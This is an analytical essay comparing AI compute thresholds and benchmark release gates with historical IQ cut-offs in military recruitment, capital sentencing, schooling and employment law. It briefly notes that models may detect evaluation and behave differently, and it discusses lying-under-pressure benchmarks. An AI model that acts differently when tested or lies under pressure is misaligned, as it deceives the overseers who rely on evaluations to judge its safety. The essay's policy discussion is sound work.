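Epoch AI put the growth in pretraining compute at four to five times a year in 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, similarly reports that the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. At 4.5 times a year, training runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, which is the whole distance between the EU's threshold and California's. Extending the trend from GPT-4 in March 2023 to December 2026 gives:

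2 × 10²⁵ × 4.5³·⁷⁵ ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ operations

That would be roughly 600 times the EU's threshold. The figure is an extrapolation for the largest training runs. It fits typical frontier models badly, because Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 releases used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The number of models above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold has still grown quickly. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30. Few had passed 10²⁶, and xAI's Grok 3 was probably the first known model to do so. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶.

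Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, defined relative to the largest training run so far. It would capture 14 to 16 models every year. This is like re-norming an IQ test, and it suits a law meant to cover the leading models. But developers would find it harder to plan for, because another company's training run could change whether their own model was covered.

Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and then reviewing it periodically. That would take many older and weaker models out of the presumption, along with most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier.

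### The same capability from smaller runs

Better algorithms are a bigger problem than growing budgets for a law that aims at a fixed level of danger. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computation, so a threshold that once caught every model with a dangerous skill will start to miss some. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn expect this to make existing compute thresholds obsolete. Their examples include Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as comparable models trained on six times as many tokens.

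In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is close to a threefold fall each year. Their uncertainty range, from five to 14 months, runs from roughly a fivefold yearly fall to a twofold one. Ho and Denain's later work on the capability index produced a somewhat higher estimate than earlier studies. The rate matters a great deal for a capability that first required 10²⁶ operations:

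| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 8 × 10²³ | 1.4 years |

At the middle rate, a capability that initially requires a training run above California's threshold would be achievable three years later with a run well below the EU's.

Real models show both kinds of drift. The scores here come from Epoch AI's capability index, and the operation counts for Llama and Gemma come from the standard formula:

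| Model | Released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | About 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 127.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | About 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 130.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Not published | 154.0 |

The first three scores have wide, overlapping error ranges, so by this index the models are about equally capable. Llama is above the EU's threshold and Gemma is well below it. Under a relative construct, the threshold wrongly includes Llama, because by November 2025 both models were far behind the most advanced ones. If GPT-4's abilities were dangerous in themselves, the threshold wrongly excludes Gemma, which matched them two years later with about a ninth of GPT-4's compute.

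That ninefold fall matches a rate of threefold a year, but these two models are only an illustration. Google distilled Gemma partly from a larger model, and the count doesn't include the larger model's training.

A regulator could try to correct for better algorithms as courts correct IQ scores, by multiplying each operation count by an efficiency factor. Anthropic's earlier safety policy used such a measure, called effective compute. This correction requires an agreed rate of improvement, which is even less stable than Flynn's rate for IQ scores. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

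Epoch AI argues that legislators could keep up with better pretraining algorithms by revising the threshold from time to time, but that developers have also changed what they spend compute on. Microsoft put about a quarter of the pretraining budget for its Phi-4 model into generating synthetic data. When Epoch AI wrote in 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, though from a small base and at a rate that could not last long. An operation adds a different amount of capability in each of these stages, so no single yearly rate can convert an old count into a new one.

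Lowering a threshold to account for better algorithms would also cover more models that are far behind the frontier, while raising it to keep up with growing budgets would exempt more models that can do what once seemed dangerous. A legislature therefore has to decide whether its threshold is meant to track dangerous capability or closeness to the frontier before it can say which way the number has drifted. California's legislators left this unclear when they aimed SB 53 at the frontier but justified it by catastrophic risk. The state's technology department must assess the law's definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027.

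### When benchmarks run out of room

Capability evaluations avoid some of this drift because their tasks stay the same. A model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks in 2026 has done as well as a model that solved 60% of them in 2024. If every new model passes a 60% threshold, the reason may be that they all have the dangerous skill.

The meaning of a score can still change if developers train on similar tasks or the answers leak. Practice causes a comparable problem for IQ tests. Winter and colleagues describe a boy whose score on the non-verbal part of a Wechsler test rose from 74 to 86 when he retook it nine months later, about as much as they would expect from familiarity alone. The link between a score and real harm can also change. Once software companies have fixed a type of flaw, a model's skill at finding it in an old set of programs is less of a threat.

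*Saturation* is a different problem. It begins when the best models approach a perfect score, where a given gain in capability is harder to detect. This can happen quickly. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a mathematics competition at the start of its reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 training steps, using about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining of its base model, according to Epoch AI.

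The S-shaped curve behind Epoch's index gives a rough idea of the effect. Take a benchmark with 200 independent tasks and a slope of 1:

| Observed score | 95% range of the score | Width of that range in capability units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% to 57% | 0.6 |
| 95% | 92% to 98% | 1.5 |

The range near the top looks narrower but covers more than twice as much capability. A regulator who used such a benchmark to enforce a limit on capability growth might see models improve from 95% to 97% and conclude that progress had almost stopped.

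Evaluators can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but the old pass mark then no longer fits. A model that scored 95% on the old tasks might score 20% on the new ones, much as the schoolchildren in Kanaya's study lost points when their test changed. Test publishers handle this by giving both editions to the same people, and Epoch's index links benchmarks in a similar way. The method works best while models still get different scores on the old benchmark, so evaluators need to introduce the new one before the old one saturates.

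## Misuse: scores used beyond their purpose or bent by interested parties

Norms go out of date without anyone intending it. Misuse begins with a choice by someone who applies, interprets or produces a score, and it takes three forms:

- *Unsupported use* means relying on a score for a purpose or population without evidence that it works there, as Goddard did at Ellis Island.
- *Over-reading a cut-off* means treating it as a verdict on everyone or everything on one side of it.
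- *Score shaping* means changing the number because something now depends on it.

These three kinds of misuse need different remedies. Unsupported use calls for more research, and over-reading calls for rules that allow other evidence. Both can happen even when the score is accurate. Score shaping makes the score itself wrong, so the remedy is to keep people with a stake in the result away from the measurement.

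### Project 100,000

In August 1966 the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, announced that the military would take men it had been rejecting for low test scores. The new rules admitted many more men who scored between the 10th and 30th percentiles on its entrance test, equivalent to IQs of roughly 81 to 92. The program, called Project 100,000, took in 341,127 men from October 1966 to December 1971, according to *Reassessing Project 100,000* (Warne, 2026). About 91% entered under lower mental standards and the rest under lower medical standards. Their median IQ was 83, and more than a third were Black.

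McNamara presented the project as a way out of poverty. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Project 100,000* quotes a speech in which he promised poor men skills that would "reverse the downward spiral of human decay". He thought many of them scored badly because the tests suited affluent, classroom-trained people, and that better teaching would bring out their ability. Critics have called the project a cynical way to fight an unpopular war without drafting the middle class. Warne disagrees, because the idea grew out of earlier anti-poverty plans and McNamara's speech did not mention a shortage of men. But the services needed more men as the war grew, and they would probably have lowered their standards anyway.

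The military had good reason to use its entrance test to predict who would struggle in training. But McNamara used it to select men whom two years of service would supposedly lift out of poverty, and nobody had evidence for that use.

Most of the men served satisfactorily, but they did worse than others on almost every measure:

| Outcome | Project 100,000 | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Passed basic training | 94.6% | 97.5% |
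| Court-martialled within about two years | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Reached the rank of E-4 or higher within about two years | 66.7% | 81.6% |
| Unemployed in 1986–87 | 16% | 3% (non-veterans) |

The Navy tried to train 30 of these recruits, with IQs between 85 and 90, to repair airframes. It gave them extra help and let them repeat courses. More than 85% had to repeat each of the last two courses, and six failed the final one. The usual failure rate for the whole sequence was 1.2%. The Belfer Center's *Don't Dumb Down Army*, which is critical of the project, reports that these recruits needed up to four times as much training time as other men for some tasks.

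The long-term evidence conflicts. A 1974 study found that low-scoring veterans who had finished high school earned 7.5% more at age 24 than similar non-veterans, and those who had not finished earned 12.8% more. A later study found that in 1986–87, project veterans in full-time work earned 28.2% less per hour than non-veterans. Neither study randomly assigned men to service, so the differences could come from who joined. About half the veterans in the later study said the military had helped them, and 14% said it had harmed them.

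Estimates of how many died are even less certain. One historian's figure of 5,478, or 1.6%, comes from an unnamed insider. Extrapolating from an unpublished report gives about 1,365, which Warne considers too low. In the best comparison, 4.8% of a group of project Marines died, compared with 4.2% of other Marines. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Warne concludes that the project disproved McNamara's belief in training. The project showed that the entrance test predicted performance in training and at work. But the remedial reading courses lasted only weeks or months, so the results are weak evidence of what years of better schooling might have done.

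### Research benchmarks as release gates

An AI company that makes a research benchmark score a condition of release risks using the score in a way the evidence doesn't support. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI required models to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that researchers had built to study whether models lie under pressure. xAI used the result to address the risk of losing control of a model.

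MASK may be a good measure of lying under pressure, but using it as a release gate requires evidence that the benchmark's design doesn't provide: that lying in response to these prompts predicts loss of control, and that a model that lies in 45% of cases is safe enough to release while one that lies in 55% is not.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that every audit finding should state the assumptions and conditions under which it is valid, and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The same safeguard would suit benchmark results, because it would make it harder for a company to reuse a result for a purpose the benchmark's designers had never tested.

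### Reading a cut-off as a verdict

The services lowered their entry standards for Project 100,000 but not their standards for re-enlistment, which often included a minimum test score or level of schooling. In the Army, only 32% of the project's soldiers were eligible to re-enlist. Good service could not make up for failing the standard, even though officers had watched these men work for up to two years, which is better evidence than an entrance test. Of the 8,262 of the project's men still in the military in 1983, almost a fifth had reached ranks that involve supervising dozens or hundreds of people.

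Florida over-read its IQ cut-off in the same way until *Hall*.

With AI, the likely error is calling a model safe because its training compute is below a legal threshold. Suppose 20 of 100 models are above the threshold and 10 of those are dangerous, while 4 of the 80 below it are dangerous. A model below the threshold is then less likely to be dangerous (5%, compared with 14% for all 100 models), but 4 of the 14 dangerous models are still below it. The real proportions are unknown, but some of the Anthropic models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were below the American threshold.

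The opposite error is to treat a model as dangerous because it is above the threshold. In this example, half of the models above the threshold are harmless.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In the 1970s two researchers independently described what happens when people attach consequences to a number. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued that the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor.

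Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats. Suppose an hour of ordinary teaching raises both a pupil's ability and her test score by one point, while an hour of coaching on test questions raises her score by three points but not her ability. Before anything depends on the test, ten extra points indicate ten hours of learning. Once a school place depends on it, families switch to coaching, and ten extra points may reflect no gain in ability. Under Campbell's law, the school also gets worse, because coaching has replaced teaching.

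Both are tendencies whose strength depends on how much is at stake and how easily people can change the score without changing what it is meant to measure. A person's date of birth, for instance, is hard to change even when a pension depends on it.

Project 100,000 is a possible example. Many commanders disliked the project, so from 1967 the Defense Department gave each service a quota. *The Impact of Project 100,000 on the Marine Corps* (Dawson, 1994) explains that a set share of recruits had to come from the low-scoring band. Warne reports claims that Navy and Air Force recruiters then coached bright men to do badly on the test, which would have filled the quota with men the project was not meant for. Some men who wanted to avoid the draft probably also did badly on purpose. Nobody knows how many men were in either group.

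### "Ethnic adjustment" in capital cases

A prosecutor who wants a death sentence benefits if the defendant's IQ comes out above 70. The Death Penalty Information Center reports in *Is Racially Biased Testimony Wrongly Subjecting Intellectually Disabled Defendants to the Death Penalty?* that, since *Atkins*, prosecutors in at least eight states have presented experts who argued for raising the scores of Black or Latino defendants. Sanger (2015) reports in *IQ, Intelligence Tests, "Ethnic Adjustments" and Atkins* that the usual increase is 5 to 15 points.

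The experts argue that these groups score lower on average because of biased tests or poor schools, so a low score understates a member's real ability. The most systematic version of the adjustment replaces the norms for the whole population with norms for the defendant's own group:

adjusted IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Charles Hinkin, a psychologist who testified for the prosecution in California, said the gap between Black and white average scores was once 15 points and more recently about ten. A score of 68 becomes 78 when rescaled against a group average of 90 with a standard deviation of 15. An expert in Missouri proposed adding three to six points because the test was "culturally prejudiced", and several others gave no calculation.

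Some courts accepted this testimony without examining its scientific basis. An Ohio appeals court did so in 2005 in the case of a defendant who had scored 69. In *Hodges v. State* (2010), Florida's supreme court let a judge discount a Black defendant's low scores after an expert testified that IQ tests underestimate the intelligence of African Americans in particular. At the time, Florida treated scores above 70 as final, so, as Sanger observes, the state applied its cutoff strictly in only one direction.

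In Texas, Ramiro Hernandez scored 62 on a full IQ test with American norms and 70 when an expert used Mexican norms. *Texas Court Decision Upheld* recounts that he had scored 52, 54 and 57 on other tests. A federal appeals court let the adjusted score stand and upheld his death sentence in 2013, and Texas executed him the following year.

Hernandez's case is the hardest to judge because he may have grown up in Mexico, and American norms can be misleading for someone raised elsewhere. But the remedy for that is a test suited to the person or a wider margin of error. An average difference between groups doesn't show whether bias lowered one defendant's score, or by how much.

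Sanger, a defence lawyer who has litigated the issue, makes two further objections. First, intellectual disability is defined by comparison with the whole population, and choosing a lower-scoring comparison group can raise anyone's score. A defendant compared only with himself would score 100. Second, poverty, abuse and trauma can reduce a child's actual ability, so an adjustment that cancels their effect on the score hides a real disability. This objection is especially strong because *Atkins* protects people with impaired intellect regardless of the cause.

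The practice shapes scores and also uses demographic group norms for a purpose they don't support. Neuropsychologists developed these norms mainly to detect brain injury. A doctor checking whether a patient has lost ability can sensibly compare him with people of similar background, but that comparison doesn't show whether he is disabled relative to everyone else.

Experts have also adjusted the other half of the diagnosis, everyday functioning, by treating a defendant's difficulties as normal for his background. George Denkowski, a psychologist who testified against 16 Texas death-row prisoners, did this. Texas had already executed several of the 16 when the state licensing board reprimanded him in 2011. He paid a $5,500 fine and agreed to stop evaluating defendants for intellectual disability.

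California turned against ethnic adjustment in two steps. In *In re Robert Lewis, Jr* (2018), the Supreme Court of California adopted a finding that Lewis was intellectually disabled, despite Hinkin's testimony that he was not. Sanger, who represented Lewis, called the decision a significant rejection of ethnic adjustment, according to Death Penalty Focus' *CA Supreme Court overturns death sentence of intellectually disabled man*. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2512* (2020) then prohibited any change to intelligence test results based on race, ethnicity, national origin or socioeconomic status. It passed 57 to 0 in one house and 29 to 1 in the other, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *California Legislature Passes Racial Justice Package Affecting Death Penalty Practices*. The ban covers only test results, so it does not expressly stop an expert from explaining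 away problems in everyday life, as Denkowski did.

### Feigned low scores

Defendants have the opposite incentive, since a low enough score can save their lives. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in his *Atkins* dissent that they could easily feign the symptoms of intellectual disability. Examiners therefore often add *effort tests*, tasks so easy that nearly everyone who tries does well.

Some effort tests can provide strong evidence that a person failed on purpose. On 50 two-choice questions, a person who guesses will get about 25 right. The chance of getting 15 or fewer is about 0.3%, so someone who does that badly probably knew the answers and avoided them. But most effort tests use a much higher cut-off, and publishers often set it without testing many people with intellectual disabilities, who fail more often even when they try. Applying such a cut-off in these cases is also unsupported.

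Suppose that of 100 defendants, 75 are disabled and trying their best, and 25 are feigning disability. If the effort test flags 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, it flags 15 honest defendants and 20 dishonest ones. A court that treated a flag as proof of feigning would be wrong about 15 of the 35 people flagged, or about 43%.

Old records are a better safeguard against deliberately low scores. A child who scored 65 at school, years before any crime, was not trying to avoid a death sentence. Courts already look for such records because intellectual disability must begin in childhood.

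### Choosing which AI results to publish

Companies can shape a score without altering a single result, by publishing only the best one. The best-documented AI case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. On its scale, a 100-point lead means that a model should win about 64% of the time:

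1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, showed that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the final version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered their own models and found that extra entries raised the best score even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

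The site's operators replied that they had publicly described their policy on pre-release testing and that any company could submit more models. They also thought the simulation was flawed, because the highest-scoring of several versions may actually be the best one.

They have a point about the simulation. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies that the versions' scores had a standard deviation of about 65. With 3,000 votes for each version, chance in the voting produces a standard error of only about six points, so the best of ten identical copies would gain only about ten. Most of the simulated 100 points must therefore reflect real differences between versions.

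But a version can win more votes without being better at anything else. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a typical user finds an answer, not how well a model handles long and consequential tasks. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released for download ranked far lower. The operators could reduce both problems by publishing how many versions each company tested and collecting new votes on the released version.

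Safety tests reverse the usual incentive to score well, because a company may prefer a low score for hacking or biological skill. Kaplan had a similar worry about limits on pretraining loss. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They want auditors to choose their own measures, and they want rules that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

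### When a score is better than discretion

Even a flawed score can prevent worse decisions, so these abuses don't show that officials would decide better without scores. The best evidence comes from *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* (Card and Giuliano, 2016), a study of a large Florida school district. Children needed an IQ of 130 to enter the district's gifted programme, or 116 if they came from poor families or were still learning English. Until 2005, teachers and parents chose which children to refer for testing. The district then gave every second-grader a short non-verbal test and referred the high scorers for a full IQ test, without changing either cut-off.

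The share of disadvantaged children in the programme rose from 1.4% to 4.3%. Adjusted for existing trends, the odds of being placed in it rose by 74% for Black children and 118% for Hispanic children, with little change for white children. The newly identified disadvantaged children had an average IQ of 124.5, about the same as those the old system had found, and a fifth of them scored 130 or more. Adults had been overlooking children who easily met the standard. When the district suspended the screening to save money, the overall share of children identified as gifted fell back to its earlier level.

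This is strong evidence about one district. Gifted placement rates in similar Florida schools barely changed over the same years, so a statewide trend is unlikely to explain the result. But the lower cut-off for disadvantaged children probably contributed to it, and a district that required a score of 130 from everyone might have identified far fewer of these children as gifted.

Later results suggest that being identified for a gifted programme mattered. Card, Chyn and Giuliano (2026), in *How a Gifted Program Impacts Disadvantaged Students*, studied about 3,500 disadvantaged students with IQs near 116. Among boys, 74% of those in the programme finished high school on time and went straight to college, compared with 46% of similar boys who had just missed the cut-off. Girls gained little. The programme didn't raise later test scores, but the boys took harder courses and got better grades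 in mathematics. The boys who just missed the cut-off were nearly identical to those admitted and would probably have benefited too.

Some scores were also adjusted to reach the cut-off. Card and colleagues left out students who had scored from 114 to 116 because scores were bunched around the threshold, and *Evaluating the Gifted Program of an Urban School District*, a study of another gifted programme, corrected for manipulated IQ scores. Examiners can produce such bunching without intending to cheat if they give a child the benefit of the doubt on one answer. The short screening test was harder to manipulate because every child took it and a good result led only to another test.

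An AI company that has promised to "weigh all the evidence" has as much discretion as those teachers, and a large financial interest in the answer. Even a crude numerical threshold can restrain the company if it is set in advance, because the company must then act on a result it would rather explain away. This works only if the company doesn't also choose the test, run it and decide which attempt to report.

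## Legal challenge: the grounds on which score-based rules have been attacked

The Florida district used IQ tests to find able children whom teachers had overlooked, but other schools had used similar tests to move children out of ordinary classes. Parents sued to stop them in a series of American cases that began in the 1960s. The judge in such a case decides whether a rule that relies on the test breaks a statute or the constitution, not whether the test is good in general. The result often depends on which side has to prove its case.

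### Unequal effect in schools

Schools in Washington, D.C. once sorted pupils into tracks, from honours down to a basic curriculum, largely by their scores on aptitude tests. In *Hobson v. Hansen* (1967), Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that the system depended on predicting how much each child could learn. Publishers had standardised the tests mainly on white middle-class children, so a poor Black child's low score might reflect background rather than ability. Wright ordered the district to abolish the tracks, and an appeals court left most of his order in place.

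*Diana v. State Board of Education* (1970) challenged the language in which children were tested. Nine Mexican-American children in California took IQ tests in English, although their families spoke mainly Spanish, and the schools put them in classes for the "educable mentally retarded" (EMR), then the official term for children with mild intellectual disability. When a bilingual psychologist retested them, their scores rose by about 15 points on average and most scored above the cut-off. The state settled the case by agreeing to test such children in their first language as well as in English, so no judge ruled on whether the tests were lawful.

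That question came up the following year, when the families of Black children in San Francisco's EMR classes sued. In his ruling, *Larry P. v. Riles*, Peckham (1979) reported that Black children made up about 10% of California's pupils and 25% of those in EMR classes. About 15% of Black children scored below the cut-off, compared with about 2% of all children.

Judge Robert Peckham borrowed his method from employment law. Once the families had shown that the tests had an unequal effect, the state had to prove the tests valid for their purpose. Federal special education rules also required schools to validate tests "for the specific purpose for which they are used". EMR classes were for children who could not profit from ordinary lessons even with extra help, so the state needed evidence that the tests could identify such children among Black pupils. The state had no such evidence, and Peckham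 concluded that "validation has been assumed, not established, for blacks".

The state argued that the tests predicted school performance. Peckham thought this was irrelevant because a school may not refuse to teach a child who is likely to learn slowly, even though an employer may turn away someone who is likely to do the job badly. EMR classes also taught fewer academic skills, so children placed in them would fall further behind, which would make the prediction come true.

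Peckham considered the evidence on prediction anyway. In a study of 430 white and 201 Black children, scores on the Wechsler children's test correlated with grades at 0.25 for white children and 0.14 for Black children. Data from Riverside gave correlations of 0.46 and 0.20. He decided that the tests were less accurate for Black children and therefore unacceptable. The first study supports that only weakly, because samples of this size would show a gap of 0.11 or more nearly one time in five if the true correlations were equal. One of the state's experts agreed that the tests predicted somewhat less well for Black children, but attributed this partly to the narrower spread of their scores, known as range restriction.

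The tests were not the only cause of the imbalance. If the cut-off alone had decided placement, with 15% of Black children and 2% of other children below it, Black children would have filled about 45% of EMR places rather than the actual 25%. California suspended IQ testing for these placements in 1975. In 20 districts with most of the state's Black pupils, the Black share of new placements then fell only from 50% to 46%. Peckham correctly treated the fall as consistent with his view that the tests had contributed, but its small size suggests that teacher referrals and other steps in the process mattered more.

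Federal judge Robert Peckham banned California schools from using IQ tests to place Black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded" (EMR). In 1984 a federal appeals court upheld the ban under federal statutes but rejected his finding that the state had also violated the US Constitution. PastPaperHero's *Larry P. v. Riles* explains that a constitutional violation would generally have required proof of a discriminatory purpose.

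#### The same tests in Chicago

*PASE v. Hannon* (1980) concerned Chicago's schools, where Black pupils made up about 62% of enrolment but 82% of classes for children with mild intellectual disability. Parents challenged two editions of the Wechsler children's test and the Stanford-Binet, which were also the main tests in the California case. Judge John Grady distrusted the expert witnesses, so he went through the tests himself and printed the questions and accepted answers in his opinion. He found eight suspect items on the Wechsler tests and one on the Stanford-Binet. He thought nine were too few to cause many wrong placements, especially since children went through several stages of assessment before being placed, and he ruled for the schools.

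The judges disagreed partly because they put the burden of proof on different sides. Hardly anyone had studied how Black and white children did on each question, as a test publisher's executive admitted at the California trial. Peckham held this lack of evidence against the state. Grady did not think the schools had to prove each test free of bias if other procedures could correct its mistakes, so the lack of evidence weakened the parents' case.

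Peckham and Grady also disagreed about how much the score mattered. Peckham found that it dominated the decision in California. Grady believed that Chicago's psychologists used it as one piece of evidence and could discount it for a child from a deprived home.

Grady's method was a poor way to detect bias. Both judges objected to a question about what to do if a much smaller child starts a fight, which Black six- and seven-year-olds missed more than twice as often as white children. But Frank Miele reported in 1979 that, relative to the rest of the test, the question was slightly easier for Black children than for white children. Specialists now look for biased questions by comparing children who have the same total score. This comparison misses a bias that affects every question equally, because such a bias lowers the total scores too. Peckham was worried about this kind of bias, and reading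 the questions could not have ruled it out. On the evidence available, his demand for outside proof was the better approach, though it guaranteed that the state would lose.

No higher court resolved the conflict. Chicago soon gave up using the tests for these placements as part of a desegregation settlement.

#### What the California ban became

In 1986 Peckham extended his ban to cover almost any Black child referred for special education. Some Black parents sued in 1988 because they wanted their own children to have access to IQ testing, and he lifted the extension in 1992 (Education Week, 1992). The original ban remains in force although the EMR category no longer exists, according to *Special Education Assessment of African American Students*, a memo from California's education department (Calomese, 2022). The ban also covers any "substantial equivalent" of that category, but the court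 has never held a hearing on what would count as one. No one has used the process Peckham set up for approving a test.

Parts of the case would be harder for parents to bring now. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the civil rights rules against unjustified unequal effects in federally funded programmes. Parents can still use the special-education statutes, which require that tests be valid for their purpose and that no single score decide a child's placement.

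### Relation to the purpose: employment tests

Peckham took his method from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Before 1965, Duke Power, a North Carolina power company, had hired Black workers only for its labour department, where the highest wage was lower than the lowest wage in any other department. On the day the employment part of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company began requiring new applicants for its other departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as have a high-school diploma. It set the pass marks near the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

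Thirteen Black employees sued. The question, as Burger, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, framed it, was whether an employer could impose such requirements when they disqualified Black applicants at a higher rate and nobody had shown that they were significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court unanimously held that it could not, whatever its intentions. Later cases turned this into three steps:

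1. The worker shows that the test screens out one group disproportionately.
2. The employer must then show that the test has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that another method would serve the employer as well with less unequal effects.

*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) settled how good the employer's evidence had to be. A paper mill required a score of 100 on the Revised Beta Examination, which descended from the Army's test for recruits who could not read, and 18 on another short intelligence test. Shortly before the trial, the company hired a psychologist to validate the tests. He compared employees' scores with their supervisors' rankings in ten groups of jobs and found significant correlations for some tests in some groups.

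The Supreme Court rejected the study. The supervisors had ranked people against a vague standard that each could interpret differently, which measurement theorists would call a failure of the criterion. The sample consisted largely of experienced white workers in higher jobs, while the company was using the tests on inexperienced applicants, many of them Black, which is a failure of extrapolation. The ruling gave employers a strong reason to commission better studies before adopting a test.

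A year later, *Washington v. Davis* (1976) limited where the method applies. Black applicants to the Washington police failed a test of verbal ability about four times as often as white applicants. They sued under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and the Court held that a challenger must prove that the government meant to discriminate. Unequal effects alone are not enough. The justices worried that any other rule would cast doubt on a vast range of tax, welfare and licensing laws. They also accepted evidence that the test predicted performance in police training, without requiring proof that it predicted performance on the job.

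The two lines of cases are compatible because Griggs interpreted a statute. A government or employer has to justify a test's unequal effects only if a legislature has imposed that duty, and the strength of the psychological evidence doesn't matter unless the duty applies.

#### The 1991 ban on adjusting scores

An employer worried about a lawsuit could avoid unequal results by changing the scores. From 1981 the US Employment Service did this for a general aptitude test it gave to job seekers, ranking each person only against others of the same racial or ethnic group. Suppose that two groups average 100 and 85, each with a standard deviation of 15. A score of 100 puts a member of the first group at the 50th percentile and a member of the second at the 84th. An employer who saw only the percentiles would think the second person much stronger, although both had the same score.

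A National Academy of Sciences panel defended adjusting test scores by group in 1989. It reasoned that the test predicted job performance only modestly, so employers who relied on it would wrongly reject many people who could do the work well, and these errors fell more heavily on lower-scoring groups. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote the Griggs approach into statute but made it unlawful to adjust employment test scores, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

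Because employers may not adjust test scores by race, an employer whose test has unequal effects can validate it, replace it or lower the cut-off for everyone. The ban applies only to employment, so it did not stop prosecution experts from raising the IQ scores of Black and Latino defendants in capital cases. These experts compared defendants with their own racial or ethnic group, as employers had done with applicants before the ban. The adjustment in hiring was meant to open jobs to people in those groups, but raising defendants' scores exposed them to execution.

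### Rebutting the presumption in the EU

An AI developer can't use Griggs against a compute threshold, because no law protects companies from rules that affect some of them more than others. But under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a provider that notifies the Commission of a model above 10²⁵ operations may argue that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not convinced, the higher duties apply.

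A provider whose model the Commission has designated individually can also ask for a reassessment, but it must wait at least six months after the designation and give new reasons. A rival's release of a much stronger model might count as a new reason, since the Act's standard of comparison for capabilities is the most advanced models.

A provider has two months after a refusal or a designation to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. It could argue that the Commission broke the required procedure, misread the Act or made an obvious error in assessing the evidence. On complicated technical questions, EU judges usually check only for obvious errors, so a provider with mixed benchmark results would probably lose. A provider would have a real chance if the Commission had ignored its evidence.

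In the same case, the provider could argue that the threshold itself is unlawful. To win, it would have to show that the threshold was manifestly inappropriate to the Act's aims, which is very hard. Amazon tried a similar argument against the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives extra duties to online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It argued that a large online shop does not create the systemic risks the law was meant to address. The General Court rejected this in November 2025 and left legislators largely free to set such thresholds.

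Challenges to individual classifications have gone better, though not always. Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, presumes that companies above certain size thresholds are "gatekeepers". Companies can rebut the presumption with arguments that "manifestly call into question" whether it applies, a phrase the Commission also uses in its AI guidelines. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued that most of its market value came from China, but the General Court ruled against it in 2024. That same year, the Commission accepted that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing should not be designated, although both met the thresholds. Regulators had market data on how many businesses depended on those services, whereas there is no equally accepted measure of whether an AI model poses a systemic risk.

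### Agencies, legislatures and deference

American courts scrutinise a number more closely if an agency picked it than if a legislature did. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal court may set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency must show that it considered the relevant evidence and explain how that evidence supports its choice. If the Commerce Department had finalised its 2024 proposal to collect reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a company could have demanded a reason for that threshold. Nobody can bring this kind of claim against SB 53, because California's legislature put the number in the statute.

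One federal agency, the Treasury, does have compute thresholds in force. Since January 2025, its rule has prohibited certain American investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ for systems trained mainly on biological sequences (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn). Above 10²³, investors must notify the Treasury. An investor could in principle challenge those figures as arbitrary, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security. New York rules may also be open to challenge later, because the RAISE Act lets the state's Department of Financial Services write them.

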